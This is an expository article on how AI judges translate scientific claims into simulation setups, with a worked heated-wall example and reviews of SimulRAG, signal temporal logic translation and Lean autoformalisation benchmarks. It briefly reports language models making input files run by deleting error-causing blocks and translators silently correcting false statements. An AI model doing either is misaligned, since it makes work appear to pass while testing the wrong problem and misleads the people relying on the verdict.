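# Turning scientific claims into simulation setups: how AI judges specify a test, and how the specification can be checked

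## What it takes to test a claim by simulation

A scientific simulation calculates how a physical system behaves from a mathematical description of it. An engineer describes a wall, a pipe or a molecule in equations and numbers. A program called a solver computes the resulting temperatures, flows or motions, and the engineer reads off the quantity that matters. Simulations replace experiments that would be too slow, too expensive or too dangerous. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions nuclear reactors, where solving the wrong equations can distort the estimate of how much power a core can sustain.

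Language models can now write the input for such programs from a description in plain words. Song and colleagues name MOOSEnger for the engineering simulator MOOSE, MetaOpenFOAM for fluid flow, and AutoFLUKA for radiation transport. The same ability lets a language model act as a judge. The model receives a claim, meaning a scientific statement in ordinary language, and must use its tools to decide whether the claim holds.

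An AI judge could assess a claim from its training alone. Its answer might be right, but a reader could check it only against the judge's own explanation. If the judge runs a simulation instead, anyone with the input file can reproduce the result. However, the simulator solves only the problem in that file, and whether that problem matches the claim is still the judge's opinion.

Numerical error is a separate subject with well-established remedies, so we assume here that the solver accurately solves whatever problem the judge enters. The remaining question is whether the judge entered the right problem.

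### The parts of a specification

A specification is everything that defines one simulation test. For example, a test might involve a wall that is 0.1 m thick and has a thermal conductivity k of 3 W/m·K. Its inner face is at 100 °C, and its outer face loses heat to air at 20 °C at a rate of h = 2 W/m²K (watts per square metre for each degree of difference). The claim is "the outer face stays above 60 °C".

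The domain is the region the calculation covers. For the wall, it can be a line from x = 0 at the inner face to x = L = 0.1 m at the outer face. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, gives the examples of a channel with a step in its floor and the space around an atom out to fifty times the Bohr radius. Choosing a domain involves judgement, since treating the wall as a line leaves out its corners, edges and windows.

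The governing equations relate the unknown quantity to the data. For heat in a solid, they express a balance in which heat that flows into a thin slice and does not flow out warms the slice. Once temperatures have stopped changing, and if nothing inside the wall produces heat, the balance reduces to d²T/dx² = 0. Every straight-line temperature profile satisfies this equation, so the equation alone does not determine the temperature. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models clarify incomplete or contradictory scientific requests, includes a dialogue that shows the difficulty. A simulated user asks for the steady temperature in a slab and supplies an equation, but not the slab's length or its two end temperatures. The assistant model asks for all three values and each time is told to make a reasonable assumption. It chooses a slab 1 m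 long with ends at 100 °C and 25 °C. Another model could choose other equally reasonable numbers and would then solve a different problem.

The judge imposes boundary conditions at the edge of the domain. They can fix the value there (a face at 100 °C), fix the flow across the edge (no heat passes), or relate the two, as when a face loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. Initial conditions give the state at the start, and only time-dependent calculations need them.

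Parameters are the numbers inside the equations and boundary conditions, here k and h. In a molecular simulation, the equation of motion is Newton's second law for each atom, and many of the parameters are in the force field, the formula with fitted constants that gives the forces between atoms. Many force fields include the Lennard-Jones formula for the energy of two atoms at distance r, 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], where ε sets how strongly the atoms attract and σ sets their size. Two judges who both write "Newton's law" but pick different values of ε are simulating different substances.

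The observable is the quantity that the judge computes from the output and bases the verdict on, such as the temperature at x = L. Yang notes that observables are rarely the full solution. In a flow simulation, the observable might be the distance behind a step at which the stream touches the floor again. The tolerance is the error the judge will accept in the observable. Finally, the decision rule turns the observable into a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "undetermined".

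### Three published lists

All three works break a specification into parts, but the parts differ. Song and colleagues use a six-part "physics contract" for MOOSE input files, a structured list of the physics a simulation should contain, which a program can check the file against. Yang proposes a six-part text format called spec.md, which any solver should in principle be able to read. Yang founded the company that develops the system under evaluation, a conflict of interest that the preprint declares, but a reader can assess the format without relying on the results. Somasekharan and colleagues describe a scientific task in nine parts. A dash in the table means that a list has no separate entry for an item, though another entry may include the information.

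| Part | MOOSE contract | spec.md | SciConvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of the study | – | – | yes |
| Domain | yes | yes, with the type of mesh | yes |
| Governing equations | yes, term by term | yes | yes |
| Parameters | yes | – (inside the equations) | yes |
| Boundary conditions | yes | yes | yes |
| Initial conditions | yes | yes, with the solver's starting guess | yes |
| Steady or time-dependent | yes | – | – |
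| Observable | – | yes | yes |
| Tolerance | – | yes | – |
| Numerical controls | – | – | yes |
| Settings of the particular tool | – | – | yes |
| Decision rule | – | – | – |

The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Song and colleagues want to know which equations an input file encodes, and that doesn't depend on which number the user will later read off. Only their list has a separate entry for whether the problem is steady or changes with time, which is easy to get wrong and changes the equation. A compact sample file in their appendix sets up flow through a porous medium with one equation term, a pressure of 1.0e6 on the left and 0 on the right, a permeability and a viscosity. The numbers have no units, and the file doesn't indicate what the user wants to find out.

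Yang needs to certify that an answer is accurate enough, so spec.md has an explicit tolerance. It puts parameters such as conductivity inside the equations entry, so a checker who wants to know where a value came from must first find it there. Somasekharan and colleagues study the conversation before any computation, so only their list starts with the objective. They also list numerical controls and tool settings, because a request for a particular program is incomplete without them.

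None of the lists contains a decision rule. Yang's tolerance comes closest, but it only sets how accurate the computed answer must be, such as within 5 per cent for a velocity profile. A perfectly accurate temperature can still be above or below 60 °C. The omission is understandable, since none of the three systems has to deliver a verdict on a claim. A judge does, so it needs the physics from the MOOSE contract, the observable and tolerance from spec.md, the objective from SciConvBench, and a decision rule that it must write itself.

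### The heated wall, worked in full

In the steady state, with no heat source inside the wall, the same heat passes through every layer of it. The temperature then falls along a straight line. If T is the temperature of the outer face, the heat flow through each square metre of wall is k(100 − T)/L. The air has to carry off exactly this amount, which is h(T − 20). Hence

k(100 − T)/L = h(T − 20).

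Writing 100 − T as 80 − (T − 20) and multiplying both sides by L/k gives 80 − (T − 20) = (hL/k)(T − 20), and therefore

T = 20 + 80/(1 + hL/k).

With the numbers above, hL/k = 2 × 0.1/3 = 0.067, and T = 20 + 75 = 95 °C. The ratio hL/k is the wall's resistance to heat flow, L/k, divided by the resistance at its surface, 1/h. The wall's resistance is one fifteenth of the surface's, so the temperature drops by only 5 degrees inside the wall and by the other 75 between the outer face and the air. The heat flow through the wall and the heat flow from the face to the air are both 150 W/m², as the equation requires. The outer face is 35 degrees above the threshold, so the verdict is "supported".

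The sentence contributed only a face, a threshold, a direction and the word "stays" to this calculation. The accompanying data supplied five numbers, and the judge chose everything in the right-hand column.

| Part | From the claim or its data | From the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | thickness 0.1 m | a flat wall without edges, corners or openings |
| Equations | – | conduction only; no heat source or moisture inside; steady state |
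| Parameters | k = 3 W/m·K | the same k at every point and every temperature |
| Inner boundary | 100 °C | the same temperature over the whole face, at all times |
| Outer boundary | air at 20 °C, h = 2 W/m²K | constant h and air temperature; no separate loss by radiation |
| Initial conditions | – | none, because the problem is steady |
| Observable | temperature of the outer face | one value for the whole face, after all change has died out |
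| Tolerance | – | 1 °C |
| Decision rule | above 60 °C | supported above 61 °C, refuted below 59 °C, undetermined between |

Most of these choices are what any engineer would make, and a few of them matter a good deal. The given h may already include radiation. If it covers only the air, and the face also radiates like an ordinary painted surface (emissivity 0.9) to surroundings at 20 °C, the same heat balance gives about 82 °C. The claim still holds, but the temperature is 13 degrees lower because of an effect that isn't mentioned in the claim. Assuming a steady state can change the verdict. If the wall starts at 20 °C and the inner face is then heated, the outer face spends some time below 60 °C, and the claim is false on a strict reading of "stays".

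### From claim to verdict

The judge turns the claim into a specification, the solver runs the specification, and the decision rule turns the observable from that run into a verdict. Each step takes the previous step's output as given.

Suppose the judge misreads "loses heat to air at 20 °C" and sets the outer face itself to 20 °C. This is equivalent to making h infinite, and the formula then gives T = 20 °C. The solver finds that the temperature falls in a straight line from 100 °C to 20 °C. The problem is well-posed, meaning that a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A finer mesh gives the same line. Heat in equals heat out, at 2,400 W/m², which is sixteen times the correct flow. The observable is 20 °C and the verdict is "refuted", even though every step after the misreading was carried out correctly.

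Yang's error bound guarantees that the computed solution lies within the tolerance of the exact solution to the problem in the specification file. It doesn't limit the error that arises when the wall in the file differs from the wall in the claim. In this example, that error is 75 degrees and the error from computing the solution is practically zero, so a more accurate solver wouldn't help. Yang acknowledges that the guarantee depends on a correct specification, and that a language model writes the specification with no proof covering that step.

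Formal checks on the file would not catch the mistaken wall either. In Yang's grammar, a spec.md file is valid if all six sections have some content, the tolerance contains a number and the equations contain a mathematical expression, so the file with the mistaken wall passes. Yang's pipeline also has a Judge Agent, which examines simulation setups and code, not scientific claims. It caught some wrong equations through clashing units or unphysical parameters, but a face at 20 °C has correct units and is physically possible.

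A silent error is one that still lets the simulation run and give plausible output. Song and colleagues illustrate five of them on one problem, the diffusion of a substance through a rectangular plate with a round hole. One version lets the edge of the hole absorb the substance when it should block it. The others drop a source term, make an uneven material uniform, solve for the steady state instead of the change over time, or start from the wrong initial state. All five produce smooth, believable pictures. The same work points out that verification and validation usually assume the input file already encodes the right equations. A measurement could expose the mistake, since a thermometer on the wall would read about 95 °C, but someone who could take that measurement would have little need for the simulation.

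A faulty specification can still give the right verdict. Suppose the judge omits the boundary condition at the outer face. In the finite-element method, which MOOSE uses, a boundary without a condition normally acts as a perfect insulator, because the term for heat crossing it drops out of the equations. The outer face then settles at 100 °C and the verdict is "supported", as it is with the correct specification, although the simulated wall loses no heat.

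## From a sentence to a proposition that a simulation can decide

The judge in the worked example needed only one run because the claim was about one wall in one set of conditions. Scientists also claim that something can happen, that it always happens, or that one thing causes another. These claims need different tests, and a single run does little to settle several of them.

### Five kinds of claim

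In the table, a case is admissible if it is compatible with everything the claim and its context say.

| Claim | What confirms it | What refutes it | What one run can never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Y can happen" | one admissible case with Y | proof that no admissible case has Y | that Y is impossible |
| "Y always happens" | proof that every admissible case has Y | one admissible case without Y | that no counterexample exists |
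| "A exceeds B" | a matched pair in which A is larger | a matched pair in which A is not larger | how A compares with B |
| "X causes Y" | Y changes when the judge changes X alone | Y stays the same whenever the judge changes X alone | what Y would have been without the change |
| "Y is about 5" | a value inside the stated tolerance | a value outside it | how wide "about" is |

The original run is sufficient to support the claim "the outer face can be hotter than 90 °C", since it gives 95 °C in conditions that the claim allows. A run with extra heat loss by radiation gives about 82 °C, but this doesn't refute the claim because it only adds a case in which the face is cooler.

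Now suppose the claim is "the outer face always ends up above 60 °C, whatever the weather". The judge tries h = 2, 5 and 10 W/m²K and finds 95, 89 and 80 °C. All three results fit the claim, but it is false. The formula T = 20 + 80/(1 + hL/k) gives 60 °C when hL/k = 1, which for this wall means h = 30 W/m²K, and a strong wind can push h above that. Because T always falls as h rises, one run at the largest admissible h covers all the smaller values. In general, a judge who can prove that the observable only rises or only falls as the parameter increases can replace a search with one run at the worst end of the range. Without such a proof, the claim could still fail at a value between those tested, however many runs succeed.

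A comparison is unreliable when its two sides differ in ways the claim doesn't mention. For example, a claim might say that "a wall 0.1 m thick has a hotter outer face than a wall 0.2 m thick". With h = 2 for both walls, the outer faces are at 95 and 91 °C, so the claim holds. If the judge instead takes h = 10 for the thin wall from a windy site and h = 2 for the thick one from a sheltered site, the thin wall's outer face is at 80 °C and the order reverses. Each run is correct for its own wall, but the wind causes most of the difference between them.

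Testing whether X causes Y requires a pair of runs that differ only in X. Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, built a system that produces such pairs for the crystallization of medicines. The system changes one process setting, keeps the others, and compares the two results. In one example, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. The language model GPT-4o, without a simulator, suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 to about 3 °C per hour to give the crystals time to grow. In the simulations, however, the crystals were larger at 5.25 than at 3. The system then advised cooling faster than 5.25, although neither run tested a faster rate.

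Keeping everything else fixed is sometimes impossible. Cooling a solution faster between the same two temperatures also shortens the process, while cooling it faster for the same duration changes the final temperature. These two setups test different causal claims, and the judge has to say which one it ran.

The judge has to turn "about" into a numerical tolerance, and a percentage tolerance for a temperature depends on the scale. Suppose the claim is "the outer face settles at about 90 °C", the judge allows 5 per cent, and the simulation gives 95 °C. Five per cent of 90 is 4.5 degrees, so the result refutes the claim. In kelvin, 90 °C is 363 K, and 5 per cent of that is 18 degrees, so the same result confirms the claim. The judge should therefore state the tolerance in degrees before seeing the result.

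### What "stays above 60 °C" means

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about signals, which are quantities that change over time. Engineers use it mainly to write requirements for machines such as cars and aircraft. Here the signal is the temperature T of the outer face. The simplest statements compare a signal with a number, as in T ≥ 60, and "not", "and" and "or" build longer statements from them. The operator G[a, b], read "always", means that a statement holds at every moment between times a and b. F[a, b], read "eventually", means that it holds at some moment in that interval.

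Each statement is either true or false, and it also gets a robustness score, which measures how far the signal is from changing the answer. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the rules for computing this score from the statement's parts. The score of T ≥ 60 at a given moment is T − 60. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. A positive score means the statement holds, and a negative score means it fails.

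Suppose the whole wall starts at 20 °C and its inner face jumps to 100 °C at time zero. The calculation now also requires the material's heat capacity per unit volume, which neither the claim nor its data included. With a typical value for masonry, 2 million joules per cubic metre per degree, the outer face passes 60 °C after about 43 minutes and then climbs towards 95 °C. The table gives the robustness of four readings of "stays above 60 °C", each covering a full day.

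| Reading | Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| always, from the start | G[0, 24 h] (T ≥ 60) | −40 |
| always, beginning within half an hour | F[0, 30 min] G[0, 24 h] (T ≥ 60) | −13 |
| always, beginning within an hour | F[0, 1 h] G[0, 24 h] (T ≥ 60) | +11 |
| always, beginning within a day | F[0, 24 h] G[0, 24 h] (T ≥ 60) | +35 |

On the strictest reading, the claim fails immediately by 40 degrees, whatever the wall's properties, because the starting temperature alone determines the result. The steady-state calculation tested the most generous reading. On readings between these two, the verdict depends on the deadline and the stored heat. The judge must therefore decide what "stays" means before it can list the parameters it needs.

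A simulation also covers only a finite time, so it cannot show that the face stays warm forever. The judge needs a separate argument for that, for example that this wall approaches a steady state.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes robustness as how much a signal can be disturbed before the statement fails. This makes it convenient for a decision rule. Since the wall's tolerance is 1 °C, the verdict is "undetermined" for scores from −1 to +1. But a score can be far from zero even when the sentence has been misread. If the outer face is wrongly fixed at 20 °C, all four readings score −40, which looks like a very safe refutation.

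### Translating sentences and searching for violations

Language models make many mistakes when they write these formulas from ordinary sentences. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 28,880 engineering requirements in English and Chinese, each with a reference formula, and a small model trained to use tools for unit conversion and arithmetic. On the English sentences, the small model's formula matched the reference exactly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22 per cent for GPT-5.4. Exact matching rejects even a formula that contains "rotational_speed" where the reference has "rpm". When people judged 100 English samples by meaning instead, the small model and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 53 per cent. On about 200 human-written requirements, the small model scored 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53 per cent.

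So nearly half the formulas were wrong even under lenient marking. Results were better on an older, more uniform set of sentences, where a version of the trained model scored 81 per cent. Scientific claims are often less precisely worded than engineering requirements, so there is little reason to expect an AI judge to do better on them without help.

Ye and colleagues examined 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4 and found that 30 contained a time operator that the sentence didn't call for. For a sentence beginning "if the current surges past 75 amperes", the model wrote a condition for the instant at which the current crosses 75, whereas the reference only required the current to be above 75. In the wall example, a judge that reads "rises above 60 °C" has to choose between the same two readings.

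Another error came from the trained model. The sentence required an antenna's pitch to stay under 1.2 degrees throughout a 120-second manoeuvre and, whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The model applied "always" only to the 1.2-degree limit, so the recovery rule applied only at the first instant. An antenna that drifted to 1 degree after a minute and stayed there would pass despite breaking the recovery rule.

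Even the reference formulas aren't fully reliable. One represents "within a 5 cm radius" as a box that extends only 5 mm to each side. Ye and colleagues also accept that a sentence may have several reasonable formulas, so a mismatch with the reference isn't always a mistake.

Once the judge has a formula for an "always" claim, it can search for a run with negative robustness, which engineers call falsification. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model for the search. The model proposes inputs, a simulator runs them, and a program computes the robustness. The model receives up to ten recent attempts before it proposes the next. In their running example, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the beginning and none later, the car reaches at most 119.6 within the 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly afterwards, so the robustness is +0.42.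 Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of −0.21, so that run is a counterexample.

The tests covered 21 requirements, with ten searches for each and at most 100 simulations per search. On 14 requirements the method matched or beat the best of the established tools, and on six of these it found a violation in the first simulation of every search. The language model does better when the prompt explains what the inputs mean. A smaller model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit when it was given only numbered inputs, and 1.4 when the prompt named the throttle and the brake and stated the requirement.

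The method found no violations of four other requirements in any of its ten searches, although the best competing tool found violations of all four every time. Two of the four concern the car's gears. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness changes in steps and, between steps, gives the search little indication of which inputs to try next. On a fifth requirement, for a neural-network controller, the language model found a violation in one search out of ten, while random sampling found one in all ten, though it was allowed more simulations. A judge that relied on the language model's search alone would have reported "supported" for four false claims.

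The same method works for "can" claims if the judge looks for a positive score instead of a negative one. But a failed search doesn't show that the claimed outcome is impossible.

### SimulRAG: checking an answer against a simulator

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these steps in one system. It checks a language model's answers against one of three simulators, which cover local temperature under different emissions, influenza outbreaks in the United States, and city traffic. One of its questions is how much the temperature in the city of Chaiwu will change between 1994 and 2041, given a high-emissions scenario and stated increases in carbon dioxide and methane.

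1. The language model writes five answers without using the simulator.
2. It splits each answer into short factual claims, known as atomic claims, and merges the duplicates.
3. A program gives each claim a confidence score, which is higher when more of the five answers support the claim.
4. GPT-4o reads the simulator's handbook and decides whether the simulator could check the claim. Only claims that pass this test and have low confidence go on to be checked.
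5. The model extracts the simulator's parameters from the question, the simulator runs once, and a template turns its output into text.
6. The model compares each selected claim with that text. If they agree (alignment), it keeps the claim. If they conflict (contradiction), it corrects the claim. If the text doesn't settle the matter (indeterminate), it leaves the claim and its confidence score unchanged.
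7. The system drops claims with low confidence and writes a final answer from the rest.

The three outcomes in step 6 correspond to "supported", "refuted" and "undetermined", but a contradicted claim is rewritten, whereas a judge would report it as refuted. The published pseudocode also raises the confidence of every selected claim to the maximum, including those that the simulation couldn't settle, so a judge that followed it would turn "undetermined" into "supported".

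Step 4 removed 34.5 per cent of the climate claims, 41 per cent of the influenza claims and 50.4 per cent of the traffic claims, and human reviewers agreed with most of these decisions. A simulator can't test a claim about a quantity it doesn't compute, such as rainfall in a model that outputs only temperature. It also can't test a claim about a cause it leaves out, and this case is more dangerous because the simulator still returns a number. Suppose a judge tests "damp changes the temperature of the outer face" with the conduction-only model of the wall. That model has no moisture, so the "damp" and "dry" runs are identical and both give 95 °C. The correct verdict is "undetermined", even though the zero difference looks like a refutation. The judge should also give the reason for the verdict, because a more accurate run can help when a result is too close to the threshold, whereas a missing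 process requires a different simulator.

The program in step 5 rejects a set of parameters if the format is wrong, a name isn't in the handbook or a value is out of range. In 600 trial calls, these checks led to 30 retries, 23 of them because of wrong names. The program would accept a wrong year within the permitted range. Xu and colleagues attribute only about 5 per cent of the system's errors to parameter extraction, but their questions make extraction unusually easy. They built the questions from the simulators' lists of inputs, so a typical question already states the settings the simulator needs, which a claim from a scientific article rarely does.

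The benchmark has 1,000 questions each on climate and influenza and 200 on traffic. Xu and colleagues made it by running the simulators with random settings and having a language model write questions and reference answers from the output. Compared with the best simpler method that used the same simulators, SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4 per cent more true claims on average, and the proportion of true claims was 16.3 per cent higher. When SimulRAG checked only 45 per cent of the claims, its score was within 3.6 per cent of its score when it checked them all.

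These figures measure agreement with the simulators, because the reference answers come from the same programs that the system consults. The prompt in step 6 also includes an instruction to treat the simulation output as "100% correct". If the climate simulator were wrong by two degrees for Chaiwu, the scores would barely change. In four of the five published samples of traffic questions, a "green wave" of coordinated traffic lights cuts idling time by exactly 93.1 per cent, whether traffic demand rises by 22 per cent or falls by 31 per cent. The reduction is very unlikely to be so constant in real traffic, but a system earns full marks for repeating the number. Some reference claims also go beyond what the simulator computes. One asserts that the green wave "improves the driver experience", but the simulator supplies only travel times, idling and emissions.

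### What a claim loses when it is split

The reference answer for Chaiwu contains the claim "The total projected temperature change is an increase of 1.08°C". The city, the years and the emissions scenario appear only in the question. SimulRAG can still check the claim because it takes the simulation parameters from the question, but a judge that received only the claim could not set up the run. The drawback is that if an answer adds that warming would be smaller with lower emissions, SimulRAG still compares this claim with the single run for the high-emissions scenario.

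Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict on a claim. For example, they consider the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

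A judge can apply the same test with a simulator. Suppose the source says "in still air, the outer face stays above 60 °C" and the extracted claim omits "in still air". A judge that assumes a strong wind, with h = 40, finds 54 °C and refutes the claim, even though it holds in still air, with h = 2. Running the simulation with and without the condition shows that the omission changes the verdict. The test can only reveal missing conditions that the judge thinks to restore, so it works best when the judge still has the original text.

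Putting all the context back into the claim, however, makes it unclear which part of the longer sentence needs checking, as *DnDScore* (2024) points out. Its method therefore keeps both the short claim and the version with context. This suits simulation well because the short claim supplies the observable and the threshold, and the context supplies the domain, boundary conditions and parameters.

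Splitting a claim can also change its logic. "The outer face always stays above 60 °C and below 100 °C" divides safely into two "always" claims, but a "can" claim doesn't divide safely. An example is "this wall can have an outer face below 60 °C while losing less than 1,000 watts per square metre". A run with h = 40 gives a face at 54 °C, and a run with h = 2 gives a loss of 150 W/m², so each half is true. But no run can satisfy both, because the heat that reaches the outer face is k(100 − T)/L, or 30(100 − T), which is more than 1,200 W/m² whenever T is below 60 °C. A judge that splits this claim will confirm both halves and wrongly report "supported".

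Atomic claims have no agreed size. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method split biographies into 20.2 claims on average and another into 32.9. Any score that counts true claims, as SimulRAG's does, therefore depends partly on how finely the system divides the text.

Some sentences are too ambiguous to split or test. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method sets aside a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on what it means. By that standard, "stays above 60 °C" is acceptable in a passage about a furnace that runs all year, because readers would assume the wall is already warm. In a passage about switching the furnace on, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the wall starts warm, so the judge should ask what the claimant meant or report a separate verdict for each reading.

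## When a simulation tests the claim that was made

After a judge decides how to read a claim, it still has to put that reading into the simulation unchanged. A specification that does this is faithful. Faithfulness needs an exact definition because a specification can pass several similar but easier checks and still test something other than that reading.

### A definition of faithfulness

Let A(c) be the set of admissible specifications for a claim c, meaning those compatible with the claim and its context. A compatible specification contradicts nothing the claimant stated, includes whatever the claim is about, and leaves the answer for the solver to calculate. For example, a test of the effect of damp needs a model that includes moisture.

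Each specification s leads to a verdict v(s). A specification is faithful if it belongs to A(c) on a reasonable reading of the claim. If s lies outside A(c), then v(s) is a verdict on a different claim, called the substituted claim. If v(s) varies within A(c), the claim's wording doesn't determine the verdict, and one faithful test gives only one of the possible verdicts.

The heated wall illustrates each situation. The outer face ends up above 60 °C whether or not the stated heat loss includes radiation, so that ambiguity doesn't change the verdict. If the wall may start cold, the verdict depends on how "stays" is read, so the sentence has no single verdict. A specification that fixes the outer face at 20 °C contradicts the stated heat loss, so it lies outside A(c).

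A specification can contain more than one run. If the claim is that the face stays above 60 °C "whatever the weather", the test covers the whole range of h, and the decision rule is that one failure refutes the claim. If the claimant never mentioned the weather, the runs at h = 2 (95 °C) and h = 40 (54 °C) belong to separate specifications, and the claim is unsettled.

### Five properties that are not faithfulness

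An input file can run and still describe the wrong physics. Song and colleagues gave three language models 220 simulation tasks and let them use error messages to repair their files. For each model, 39 or 40 per cent of the tasks ended with a file that ran but did not match the intended physics closely enough. The test for running was lenient, since a file passed if the solver started before the first error. Language models often repair a file by deleting the block that causes the error. If that block holds the term for change over time, the file runs but the solver calculates a steady state, so a wall that starts cold would appear to be at 95 °C from the beginning.

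A well-posed problem can also be unfaithful to the claim. Suppose a claimant says only that 150 watts per square metre enter the wall's inner face and leave its outer face, and that the outer face is above 60 °C. The steady-state equation gives a drop of 5 degrees across the wall but doesn't determine the temperature of either face. The judge can make the solution unique by fixing the outer face at 70 °C. The solver then puts the inner face at 75 °C, and the verdict is "supported". But the simulation didn't test the claim, because the judge chose the outer temperature itself.

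Jebeile (2013), in *Verification & Validation of Computer Simulations*, explains that engineers use "verification" for the check that a computer solves a model's equations exactly or almost exactly. Suppose the data give the wall's conductivity as 0.03 watts per centimetre per degree (3 W/m·K), and the judge enters 0.03 without converting it. The solver and the exact formula agree on 30 °C, so verification succeeds despite the error. The judge's verdict of "refuted" then applies to a wall with a hundredth of the conductivity given in the data.

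Validation compares a simulation's results with measurements to find out whether the equations describe the world, but only under the conditions tested. An engineer's model of this wall might match a thermometer to within a degree on calm days. If the claim is about the wall in a gale and the judge runs the model unchanged, the result is 95 °C, although a strong wind could cool the face to 54 °C.

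A test can be unfaithful even when the claim is true. The judge left out a boundary condition, so the simulated wall lost no heat at all, but the verdict was still right.

### The same problem in mathematics

Mathematicians have a similar difficulty with proof assistants, which are programs, such as Lean, that check proofs written in a formal language. Language models can translate ordinary mathematical sentences into that language, a task known as autoformalisation. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but it may not mean the same thing as the sentence the mathematician wrote.

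*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its edges, like the numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. The table gives three formal versions of the sentence for a function f on a set K. Lean accepts all three as well formed.

| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | True? |
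|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty; f is continuous on K | there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes |
| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | the same as in A | no |
| C | the same as in A | for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes, trivially |

B fails because the empty set is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur. C only reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", but this allows a different x for each y, so choosing x = y satisfies its conclusion even where no maximum exists. For example, f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, yet for every y there, f(y) ≤ f(x) holds when x = y.

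The same reversal can happen in a simulation. "From some moment on, the face is always above 60 °C" is a stronger claim than "for every moment, there is a later one when the face is above 60 °C". A face that reaches 70 °C every afternoon and drops to 40 °C every night satisfies only the weaker claim.

Mohammad and Sheikh count only A as faithful. B is the more literal translation, because the English sentence omits the condition that the set is non-empty, but A is better because mathematicians take that condition for granted. A judge may likewise add what the claimant's readers would assume, such as that a wall has no holes, but it must not change what the claimant stated.

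Their formal definition resembles A(c). It starts from all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept, each with a probability. A translation is "ε-faithful" if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is provably equivalent to a version drawn at random from this collection. Taken literally, this definition would wrongly count C as faithful, because A and C are both provable. Any two provable statements are provably equivalent, since each implies the other once both have proofs. This is why the definition of A(c) refers to what the claimant stated and not to the verdict.

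To detect bad translations, Mohammad and Sheikh have a language model write probes, which are statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original sentence. A prover then checks whether they follow from the formal version. In one example, the original sentence said that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, which is a stronger property. The translation omitted "closed", and a probe about 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 exposed the omission. The method can catch a true but irrelevant version like C only because the prover has limited tactics and 30 seconds per question. Without those limits, it would find that every true statement follows from C.

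The benchmark has 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, although the published breakdown adds up to 2,132. Fixed rules introduced the errors in the faulty translations, for instance by dropping an assumption. The probes caught 89.6 per cent of the faulty translations and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the correct ones. A language model asked to judge the translations caught 63.3 per cent of the faulty ones, and a test of whether the statement was provable caught 41.2 per cent. Lean's check that a statement is well formed, the nearest equivalent of checking that a simulation input file runs, caught only 11.4 per cent.

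These results favour the probes somewhat, because Mohammad and Sheikh designed them around the same kinds of error they put into the benchmark. A separate set of 384 translations by a language model is a fairer test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with experts was 0.77 for the probes and 0.58 for the language model's opinion. The experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

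### When the statement is wrong to begin with

A judge will often receive false claims, and a faithful translation of a false claim must also be false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators into Lean preserve mistakes. It distinguishes three failures, which carry over to simulation as follows.

| Failure | What happens | Example with the wall |
|---|---|---|
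| Error induction | a valid statement becomes false | the judge fixes the outer face at 20 °C and refutes a true claim |
| Silent correction | an invalid statement becomes true | the judge adds a heat source that makes a false claim come out true |
| Semantic drift | the meaning changes but the truth value doesn't | the judge simulates a wall that loses no heat and still gets the right verdict |

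To illustrate the silent correction, suppose the claim is "with nothing inside it producing heat, the wall's outer face settles at 110 °C". This is impossible, since the wall's only heat comes from a face at 100 °C. A judge might assume the claimant forgot something and add a source of 9,600 watts per cubic metre inside the wall. In the simulation, the outer face then settles at exactly 110 °C, and the judge reports the false claim as "supported".

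Cornish and colleagues split 1,179 correct chains of mathematical reasoning into 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each translation and its negation. If the prover proved the translation of a wrong step, this showed that the system had repaired the mistake while translating. On average, three language models judged 97.8 per cent of the changes to be real errors. In a sample of 219, human reviewers agreed with one of these models 95.9 per cent of the time.

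All four specialised translators often repaired mistakes. One of them, Goedel, made the fewest errors on valid steps overall but also repaired the most invalid steps on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training systems to produce provable statements. A judge could learn to make similar repairs if its training rewarded simulations that gave sensible results.

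Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired fewer mistakes, but their prompt told them not to correct errors and included examples of mistakes translated as written. So the comparison doesn't show that general-purpose models are more faithful by nature, though it is a reason to give a judge the same instruction.

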